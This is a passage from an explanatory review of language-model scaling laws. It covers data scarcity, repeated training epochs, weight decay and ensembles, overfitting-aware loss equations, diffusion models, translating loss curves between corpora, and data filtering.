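where y is the task score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. This form becomes a straight line after transforming the loss, so it is easy to extrapolate.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted closely. The other 28 were irregular. Some scores fell as loss improved, some rose and then fell, some were too noisy to extrapolate, and some had no visible trend. Others stayed flat and then rose steeply along an S-shaped curve, as in Wei's examples. Tasks in this last group did improve, so the share of tasks that benefited from scale is higher than the 39 percent that were predictable.

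The choice of held-out text also affected the result. Comparing models trained on different corpora requires a common test text. Lourie and colleagues tried both C4's web text and a collection of code in 100 programming languages, using models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Both training corpora follow the same curve | C4 looks much better |
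| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their task scores were the same in both columns, so changing the text used to measure loss can by itself reverse the ranking of two training corpora on a loss curve. This is probably because a model trained on RedPajama reaches a given loss on code while its English is still relatively weak, which makes it look inefficient at English tasks.

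Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten shared tasks, measuring loss on C4 for both. Magnusson's models ranged from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On Commonsense QA, scores followed a clean trend in Magnusson's experiments but rose and fell in Gadre's. The two setups differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend, but Magnusson's covered too narrow a range of loss to show one. A wider spread of models may therefore matter more than a ninth or tenth point on a curve. Lourie and colleagues excluded one benchmark because the version Gadre's group had used contained wrong answers.

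The 39 percent figure describes one set of models and tests, and these findings suggest that it could differ for others. Some of the irregularity comes from noisy or badly designed measurement, which researchers can improve. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to current practice. Averages may also be easier to predict than single tasks. Gadre's group fitted a power law between perplexity and the average error over many tasks. But a forecaster interested in one ability, such as writing working code, cannot assume that it will follow the average, and has to establish a trend for that task in the setup that the larger model will use.

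## What happens when no new training text is available?

Most of the experiments described so far gave larger models more text of the same kind, which developers can't do forever. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), who made the estimate, expected language models to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier if developers overtrained heavily. The figure includes only text good enough for training and is already adjusted for repetition, so multiplying it by a number of epochs would count repetition twice.

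Pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3%, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). When parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, four times the compute requires twice the tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and a training set that doubled every year from that size would pass 300 trillion tokens around 2030. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shortage is already worse in mathematics, code and languages with little written text.

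A developer who runs out of new text has a fixed corpus, unless they filter it or add synthetic text. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025, first published in 2023) ran the best-known experiments on repeating training data. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying the compute budget and the amount of repetition. For a given amount of compute, training for up to four epochs on a limited corpus gave almost the same loss as one pass over fresh text. With more repetition, the benefit of extra compute eventually shrank to nothing.

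To describe this, they replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla equation with an effective count:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Each epoch adds about 6 percent less to D′ than the one before, and D′ cannot exceed 16.4 times U. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

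| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 781 billion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 trillion |

The fourth epoch adds the equivalent of 85 billion fresh tokens, but the fortieth adds only 8 billion. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the loss after four epochs is only 0.003 higher than 400 billion fresh tokens would give. After 40 epochs, it is 0.022 higher than 4 trillion fresh tokens would give, a difference nearly as large as the loss gap between Chinchilla and Gopher under the same constants.

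Muennighoff and colleagues treated model size in the same way. In their equation, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the amount of unique text help less and less. Extra epochs and parameters can stop helping but can never make the model worse. Real models get worse when they overfit. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's group acknowledged this and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the equation.

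### Preventing overfitting

Kim and colleagues asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed corpus if compute were unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. A 300-million-parameter model improved for several epochs and then got worse. Even with the best number of epochs chosen for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they got from the standard recipe was about 3.75.

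Kim's group then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps increasing it, so the model is less able to memorize details that appear in only one or two sentences. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, often just because earlier recipes did. Kim's group tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs.

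| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the largest of which is about 30 times the usual value, every increase in size lowered the loss. The results fit

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. In the Chinchilla equation, the same doubling would remove only 21 percent of the parameter term, however much text there was.

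The 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained on only these 200 million tokens. More text would lower it, so it is not the irreducible loss. The estimate comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to four model sizes, which leaves little room to check the curve's shape. Repeating the procedure with three random seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02.

### Averaging many models

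Besides making one model larger, researchers can spend compute on a fixed corpus by training an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Kim and colleagues also trained several models of the same size on the same text, changing only the starting parameters and the order of the data, and averaged the scores that the models gave each possible next token. They suggest that an ensemble helps because each model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models learn different ones.

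An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered this limit to 3.27. Extrapolating to members of unlimited size as well gave a limit of 3.17.

To convert these losses into amounts of data, Kim's group measured how much the standard recipe improved with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

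| Recipe | Estimated best loss on 200 million tokens | Tokens the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 458 million (2.29 times as many) |
| Ensembles, unlimited in number and size of members | 3.17 | 1.03 billion (5.17 times as many) |

No one can train an infinite ensemble, but Kim and colleagues achieved much of the gain with models they actually trained. Their best single model gave the same improvement as 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave the same improvement as 3.75 times as much. An ensemble of five needs five times the inference compute of one member, though distilling it into one small model can keep most of the benefit.

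Models with lower loss also scored better on tasks. On three sets of fairly easy questions, the best ensemble beat the best model from the standard recipe by more than 9 percent on average. Kim's group ran these tests only after choosing the recipes by loss, so the tests could not have influenced the choice.

In another experiment, the researchers continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an open base model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3 to 30.6 after one pass with the settings from an earlier study. Smaller batches and repeated text raised the score to 35.8, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6. That is higher than the 39.2 that a single model scored after training on the full 73 billion tokens with the earlier settings, though the comparison somewhat favors the ensemble because nobody retuned the settings for the 73-billion-token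 run. Stronger weight decay didn't help in this experiment.

### Why the limit is the right measure

Researchers usually compare training recipes at the same compute budget. This suits developers with limited compute who can always find more text. A developer with limited text and spare compute can keep training larger models for as long as the loss falls. The loss at any one model size then mostly reflects where the developer stopped, and the recipe whose loss approaches a lower limit as models grow will eventually reach the lower loss.

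The two measures can rank ensemble settings differently. Training for more epochs with less weight decay makes a single 300-million-parameter model worse, so someone with a budget for one model would reject those settings. But with those settings, the loss approaches a lower limit as the ensemble grows. The limit is meaningful only if the loss keeps falling, so Kim and colleagues used the best measured loss for the standard recipe.

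Compute is never unlimited. A compute-optimal model for a single pass over 200 million tokens would have about 10 million parameters. Kim's largest single model had 140 times as many parameters and trained for 8 epochs, so it used about 1,120 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, growing that much takes about five years. I would therefore treat the limits as a guide to which methods are worth developing, and the measured gains of 2.09 and 3.75 times as better evidence of what a developer can get.

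### Equations that allow for overfitting

A developer with a finite budget still needs an equation for a given model's loss after a given number of epochs. Several groups proposed new equations in 2026, which differ in how they account for overfitting.

Lovelace and colleagues keep the Chinchilla equation, count repeated tokens as fresh, and add a separate penalty for overfitting. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reached nearly the same penalty by comparing each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. Bryant and Liu's eight-constant equation, which appeared earlier, describes the lowest loss reached during training, so its overfitting term depends on model size and unique text but not on the number of epochs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, describe the loss after tuning the weight decay and number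 of epochs for every model, so their equation has no overfitting term.

In the table, N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, k the number of epochs, and D = kU the number of tokens processed. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Law | Predicted loss | Can more epochs raise it? | Can a larger model raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
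| Muennighoff and colleagues | Chinchilla equation with effective N and D | No | No |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest form | E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P(k − 1)N/U | Yes | Yes |
| Chai and Xiong | E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G[(k − 1)N/U]^p | Yes | Yes |
| Bryant and Liu | E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ) | Does not include k | No |

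There is good evidence that an equation needs an explicit penalty for overfitting. On the runs that Lovelace and colleagues trained on repeated text, Muennighoff's formula explained 58 percent of the variation in loss even after refitting, while an equation with the simplest penalty, which has one constant, explained 95 percent. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated-text runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Muennighoff's formula can't produce that result with any choice of constants.

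A more flexible version of Lovelace's penalty has four constants:

P × (k − 1)^1.68 × (N/U^0.64)^1.35

The next table applies it to one billion unique tokens. The data term, a Chinchilla-style penalty for limited training, is the same for both model sizes.

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty, 127 million parameters | Overfitting penalty, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
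| 4 | 0.39 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

At sixteen epochs, the gain from more training is well above the penalty for the small model but far below it for the large one. By this equation, loss is lowest after about 16 epochs for the small model and 3 for the large one. Chai and Xiong trained models of these two sizes on a fixed corpus and found the minimum at about 15 and 4 epochs. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different text, tokenizers and optimizers, and the repeated runs behind Lovelace's fit stopped at 500 million parameters.

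The studies agree less on how fast the damage from repeating text grows. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the damage is nearly proportional to the number of extra epochs. Lovelace and colleagues found an exponent of 1.68, which means that doubling the extra epochs roughly triples the damage. When they fitted the same equation to Muennighoff's runs, the exponent was only 1.04, so it probably depends on the training recipe or the text.

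### How many epochs are worthwhile

The common rule that four epochs on the same text work nearly as well as an equal amount of fresh text is roughly right for ordinary training, but Chai and Xiong show that the acceptable number of epochs varies. They defined a repeated token's value by how much fresh text would give the same loss. For example, if two epochs over a billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion fresh ones, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh token. In their experiments, a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens.

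Further epochs are worth less, especially when the model processes few tokens per parameter. With 5 tokens per parameter, including repeats, the average value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. With 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65. Chai and Xiong estimate that the average falls to one half at

k = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. Muennighoff's formula, with its single constant of 15.4, puts the halfway point at about 25 epochs regardless of tokens per parameter.

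Chai and Xiong's result also explains why some findings about model size seem to conflict. On a fixed corpus, a larger model has less unique text per parameter and tolerates fewer epochs. But if the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changes.

The way text is repeated affects the loss even when N, U and k stay the same. When Chai and Xiong repeated one chunk of the corpus several times before moving to the next, instead of going through the whole corpus each time, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages also raised the loss, and repetition raised it faster for more predictable kinds of text. Any law that contains only N, U and k therefore assumes that the repeats are spread evenly.

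### Larger models or more epochs?

At first sight, a penalty that grows with model size seems to favour small models. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite once compute is plentiful: a larger model trained for fewer epochs. The simplest form of their penalty shows why. Training compute is C = 6NkU, so kN = C/(6U). Substituting this into the penalty gives

P × (k − 1) × N/U = P × (C/(6U²) − N/U)

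At a fixed budget and corpus, the first part inside the brackets is constant and the second grows with N. A larger model therefore has a slightly smaller penalty, because training for fewer epochs lowers the penalty by more than the increase in size raises it. The four-constant form gives a larger penalty for repetition and a greater advantage to larger models.

They tested the equations by training the model that each one predicted would perform best. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

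| Equation used | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Lovelace's choice also came first in two tests with smaller budgets, though by a much smaller margin in one. This is stronger evidence than a close fit, because the equation predicted the best model before anyone had trained it.

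Muennighoff's group had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced their disagreement to the Chinchilla constants behind that advice. Muennighoff's group had taken these constants from DeepMind's runs, which used similar web text but a different tokenizer and training code. The constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs, which repeated no data. Refitting them raised this to 99 percent and nearly eliminated the correction for excess parameters. The advice then reversed to larger models and fewer epochs, even though the formula for repeated data stayed the same.

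Based on their fit, Chai and Xiong instead advise increasing model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, until neither helps. With 500 million unique tokens, they put this point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any further compute within their range of models makes the loss worse. Yet Lovelace's best model in the table was trained on the same amount of unique text and has over 13 times as many parameters.

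Much of this disagreement may come from the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used one recipe for all model sizes and didn't adjust it to prevent overfitting in the larger ones. Lovelace's results show how much such an adjustment can matter. With 250 million unique tokens and the usual weight decay, raising compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations increased perplexity slightly, from 22.9 to 23.1. With ten times the weight decay, the same increase in compute reduced perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3. Stronger weight decay also cut Lovelace's estimate of P by about 70 percent and changed the recommendation at the larger budget from 3 billion parameters trained for 2 epochs to 1 billion parameters trained for 6 epochs. In single-epoch training, however, strong weight decay raised the loss.

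Bryant and Liu derive that any fixed corpus has a finite best model size, even with unlimited compute. With unlimited training, the undertraining term in their equation disappears, and the best size balances too little capacity against overfitting. Kim and colleagues found no such limit in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The two results can both be right because Bryant and Liu's equation assumes a fixed training recipe, while Kim's group retuned theirs at every model size.

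Bryant and Liu also add the price of data to the calculation. In one example, data becomes a thousand times more expensive relative to compute, roughly the price gap between web text and expert labels. The best corpus shrinks from 120 billion tokens to under one billion, the best model shrinks from 4.4 billion parameters to 210 million, and the number of epochs rises from about 3 to 1,250. The direction of these changes is believable, but the figure of 1,250 epochs depends partly on overfitting constants that they chose for illustration. It also depends on the assumption that repetition by itself does no harm, which holds only if the developer keeps the best version of the model from partway through training.

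### When more text helps larger models more

The Chinchilla equation adds separate terms for parameters and data, so going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every model size. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text and found that larger models gained more from additional text. This makes sense because a very small model can't store the information in the extra text.

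Their equation, called SoftQ, combines the two limits inside one bracket, so the scarcer resource has the greater effect. It builds on the quantization model, in which parameters and data each limit how many skills a network can learn. They fitted SoftQ to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form and 0.033 for Muennighoff's. SoftQ also fitted Kim's results best.

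SoftQ's good predictions one step ahead don't make it reliable for long extrapolations. For models of unlimited size, its fitted curve is 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is in billions of tokens. If the irreducible loss were 0.306, a perfect model would give the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 74 percent. Kim and colleagues fitted ordinary power laws to data from the same public collection and got irreducible losses between 1.89 and 1.96. The two groups' losses are not exactly comparable, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. At one trillion tokens, the SoftQ curve gives a loss of about 1.25, well below Kim's estimates of the irreducible loss. Experiments with a few hundred million tokens evidently can't determine how far loss would fall with much more text.

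### Diffusion language models

Changing the training objective might also get more out of a fixed corpus. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next token. For "Dogs chase cats", one epoch might hide "chase" and the next might hide "Dogs" and "cats", so the model gets different prediction tasks from the same text. The new objective also changes the teaching signal, because the targets are no longer always next tokens.

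Xu and colleagues write that two teams, Ni and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues, reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary models when text was scarce. The two teams' explanations include that diffusion models learn to predict text in any order and that random masking makes the training data more varied. But both teams used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim's results suggest is much too low for an ordinary model trained on repeated text.

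Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens. The table shows their results for models with 257 million parameters.

| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion models clearly outperformed ordinary next-token models with the usual weight decay, but the two were about equal with strong weight decay. The results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters. A diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on its true value, so the remaining gap doesn't show that next-token prediction is better. Xu's group also tuned the strong weight decay for ordinary models and reused it for diffusion, so diffusion might improve with its own tuning. They describe an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger regularization alone made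 an ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model competitive with diffusion.

Random masking may still help a little. Xu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but also trained the model on copies of the text with some input tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It also requires more compute per step. They report a gain of 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence of better reading because the model without masking scored 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

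### How far the results extend

Muennighoff's experiments are by far the largest of these. The studies that found large benefits from strong weight decay and ensembles used much less text. Kim's group used up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, Lovelace's repeated runs up to 800 million, and Xu's up to 400 million. The estimated stock of public text is nearly 200,000 times Kim's largest corpus.

Kim and colleagues give a reason to expect their gains to persist. They fitted loss against the amount of unique text for each recipe and found nearly equal exponents, from 0.23 to 0.24. If two recipes have the same exponent and the same floor, one always needs a fixed multiple of the other's data, so the 5.17-fold advantage would hold at any scale. But they call these fits noisy. Each curve comes from only four amounts of text, and for every recipe except the standard one, the points are themselves extrapolations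 to models or ensembles of unlimited size.

Even a constant 5.17-fold advantage would cover only about 2.4 doublings of the corpus. If demand for text doubles each year, that advantage would postpone the shortage by less than two and a half years, assuming developers could afford the compute. The evidence is more directly useful for smaller corpora. The 10 billion tokens of Icelandic in the earlier example are only about six times Kim's largest corpus, and a developer could test strong weight decay and a small ensemble on part of that text before training on all of it.

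## What happens to the law when the training text changes?

Premise 2 of the forecasting argument is that changing the training text shifts the loss curve by an amount that the old scaling law doesn't predict. Experiments on many corpora support this. In favourable cases, though, a developer can measure the shift with a few small training runs.

### Why losses on different corpora don't compare

A model's loss depends on how predictable the test text is as well as how good the model is. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six corpora and fitted a scaling law to each set of models. They estimated an irreducible loss of 2.17 for FineWeb, which consists of filtered web pages, and 0.85 for StarCoder, which consists of computer code. By these estimates, a loss of 1.5 is well above the minimum for StarCoder but lower than any model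 could reach on FineWeb.

Researchers can get around this by testing all their models on the same text, but Lourie's group found that the choice of test text can reverse the ranking of two corpora. Researchers can also compare task scores, though these are noisier than loss. Brandfonbrener's group instead looked for a rule that converts the loss on one corpus into the loss on another.

### Translating one curve into another

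Their models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest training budget was 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text, and measured each model's loss on its own kind of text. The two losses followed

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the old and new corpora, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a shifted power law, because it becomes an ordinary power law once one subtracts the irreducible losses. K rescales the reducible loss, and κ multiplies the scaling exponents. If κ is 1, the two corpora have the same exponents.

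The table shows their fitted constants for translating losses from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The last two columns give the formula's results for models whose loss on FineWeb-Edu is 1.0 and 0.5 above the dataset's irreducible loss of 1.97.

| New corpus | K | κ | E₁ | New loss when old loss is 2.97 | New loss when old loss is 2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.18 | 2.68 |
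| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 3.02 | 2.51 |
| SmolLM Corpus (mixed, mostly educational) | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.14 |

Across all pairs of corpora, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The exponents were therefore similar, even for code and English, and the curves differed mostly in their constants and irreducible losses. The fitted curves also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models well, although those models used 20 times as much compute as any model in the fit.

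A developer who has a law for one corpus needs three new numbers, K, κ and E₁, to translate it to another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested how many runs this takes. When they translated the old law using only eight models trained on the new corpus, it explained between 98.6 and 99.1 percent of the variation in loss across all 88 models, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A new law fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 97.5 percent. The old law cannot supply the new curve by itself, as Premise 2 states, but at this scale eight runs are enough to supply the missing information.

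The translation also implies that the best split of compute between parameters and data doesn't depend on the corpus. If a lower loss on one corpus always goes with a lower loss on the other at the same N and D, the same split minimizes both. This was roughly true when the researchers fitted a separate Chinchilla equation to each of the six corpora. The exponent relating the best model size to compute was always between 0.45 and 0.50.

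Predicting performance on tasks was harder. For models trained on a new corpus with 20 times the compute, the method's average error in predicting the loss on correct answers was 1.2 to 1.6 percent on the HellaSwag test. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 10 to 18 percent, depending on the variant of the method.

### Data matters more than architecture

A forecaster also needs to know which other changes would invalidate an old translation. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one part of the training setup at a time. They plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another text or on the correct answers to test questions.

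Changing the training text moved these curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved them only a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved them. Mamba, whose architecture is quite different from a transformer's, gave nearly the same curves as Llama, which is a transformer. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion training tokens. Validation loss is an average over five general text collections, and test loss is an average over the correct answers in five sets of questions.

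| Training text | Llama validation loss | Llama test loss | Mamba validation loss | Mamba test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from the exam-question benchmark MMLU, where the loss is 2.24 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 5.33 for the C4 model. But the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

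These results concern how one loss translates into another, so one architecture can still reach a given loss with much less compute than another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that some public models did not fit their curves. They suspect the cause was weight tying, in which a model uses the same numbers to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. The models they trained themselves were small, and larger ones might behave differently, although the researchers consider this unlikely.

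### A constant, an exponent or a limit

Better text could improve a scaling law in three ways. Take the data term B/D^β, with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366:

- *A lower constant.* If each token of the better text is worth two ordinary tokens, the term becomes B/(2D)^β, which is 22 percent smaller for every D. The developer needs half as many tokens at any scale.
- *A steeper exponent.* If β rises to 0.40 and B stays the same, the term falls by about half at a billion tokens and by 61 percent at a trillion. The advantage grows with scale.
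- *A different limit.* If the better text lowers the irreducible part of the loss on the test, no amount of the worse text can make up the difference.

To tell these apart, researchers have to score all the models on the same test. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with HellaSwag. In the table, κ again compares each corpus's exponents with those of FineWeb-Edu, and the limit is the estimated test loss of an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text of that kind.

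| Training corpus | κ | Estimated limit on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 | 2.12 |
| FineWeb | 1.05 | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 0.95 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.74 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder | 0.74 | 2.48 |

The four general corpora have nearly the same exponents and limits. The mathematics and code corpora have smaller exponents, by about a quarter, and higher limits. StarCoder's limit is 0.36 higher than FineWeb-Edu's, so a model trained on unlimited code would still give each token of the right answer about 30 percent less probability than one trained on unlimited FineWeb-Edu text. All three effects can therefore occur when the training text is very different from the test. The limits are extrapolations, though, and some look doubtful. The same method gives a limit of 0.07 for ARC-Easy, which would mean near certainty about every token of every answer.

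Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of different ways to clean the same web text, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of text from Common Crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it, trained over 2,000 models, and measured the loss on outside text. Both the constants and the exponents of the scaling law changed. For example, removing offensive pages raised the average parameter exponent from 0.35 to 0.43 and lowered the data exponent from 0.25 to 0.20.

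These exponents may be unreliable. Across the filters, the constant and exponent for data had a rank correlation of 0.96, a pattern that fitting error would also produce. The Chinchilla refit had the same weakness. Ardalani and colleagues also found that 59 percent of their fits put the irreducible loss close to zero, which is impossible for real text. Adding a penalty that pulled this estimate towards a value based on word frequencies reduced that share to 3 percent, and the differences between the filters remained. This makes a real change in the exponents more likely. But the penalty partly determines the irreducible loss, so the study provides little evidence about whether cleaning changes it.

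Ardalani and colleagues also report that the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the text, which conflicts with the nearly constant split that Brandfonbrener's group found. But they extrapolated that figure to the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1, nearly 20,000 times what their largest run on filtered text could have used. They also used batches of a million tokens, so their shortest runs lasted only 100 steps, and Porian's group had found that large batches distort the results of small runs. The nearly constant split has better support, at least across different corpora rather than differently cleaned versions of the same one.

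They claim that removing exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text and made training 100 times more efficient. This is hard to accept because the constants printed for the text before deduplication give a loss of about 10 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, not far below the 11.8 from guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's 128,000 tokens. Deduplication may well help a lot, but these curves are a poor basis for estimating how much.

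Other researchers have built data quality into the equation. Ardalani and colleagues describe laws that replace the token count with an effective count, which is equivalent to lowering the constant. They also describe a 2025 law by Shukor and colleagues for mixtures of sources, and cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who found that choosing training examples adaptively could beat a power law and approach exponential improvement. That result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary filtering, because most corpus builders filter once, before training starts.

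### Six years of corpora and recipes

The studies above compare corpora at one point in time, whereas Patel and Han tested public corpora and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that better corpora raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, an average of about 51 percent a year, and that better recipes raised it 3.7-fold, or about 24 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

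The 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, corpora such as UltraFineWeb drew on crawls of the whole web, filtered by classifiers trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model's performance. Over the same period, the recipes also changed from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, which altered the optimizer, the activation functions and how models represent a token's position.

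Patel and Han used task scores because losses on different corpora would not have been comparable. The scores were noisy, so they repeated runs with different random seeds. Their choice of easy benchmarks may also favour recent corpora. In Mayilvahanan's experiments, educational text greatly improved scores on exam questions but slightly lowered them on two tests of common sense. A different set of tests could therefore give a figure well above or below 12.

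Scale could change the result in either direction. Quality may matter less for larger models, as Patel and Han suspect, but corpus size matters more as compute grows. A run with 10¹⁹ operations and 20 tokens per parameter uses under 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is large enough. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla did, would take more than 150 passes over it. At that scale, a developer would need the newer corpora for their size, even if their text were no better.

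### Strict filtering or more text?

A strict filter improves the average quality of a corpus but leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests when filtering stops being worthwhile. It applies five filters from existing training pipelines to a random sample of about 670 million Common Crawl tokens.

| Filter | Tokens kept | Passes needed to equal one pass over the unfiltered sample |
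|---|---|---|
| Requires common English words | 50.4% | 2.0 |
| Removes documents that repeat themselves | 45.3% | 2.2 |
| English only | 28.2% | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% | 7.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (adds deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 48 |

Researchers trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on an unfiltered sample of text and on filtered versions of it. They trained for increasing numbers of steps and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice, and the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on it than on most of the filtered versions. But from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough did best with the unfiltered text, reaching a lowest average loss of 3.37.

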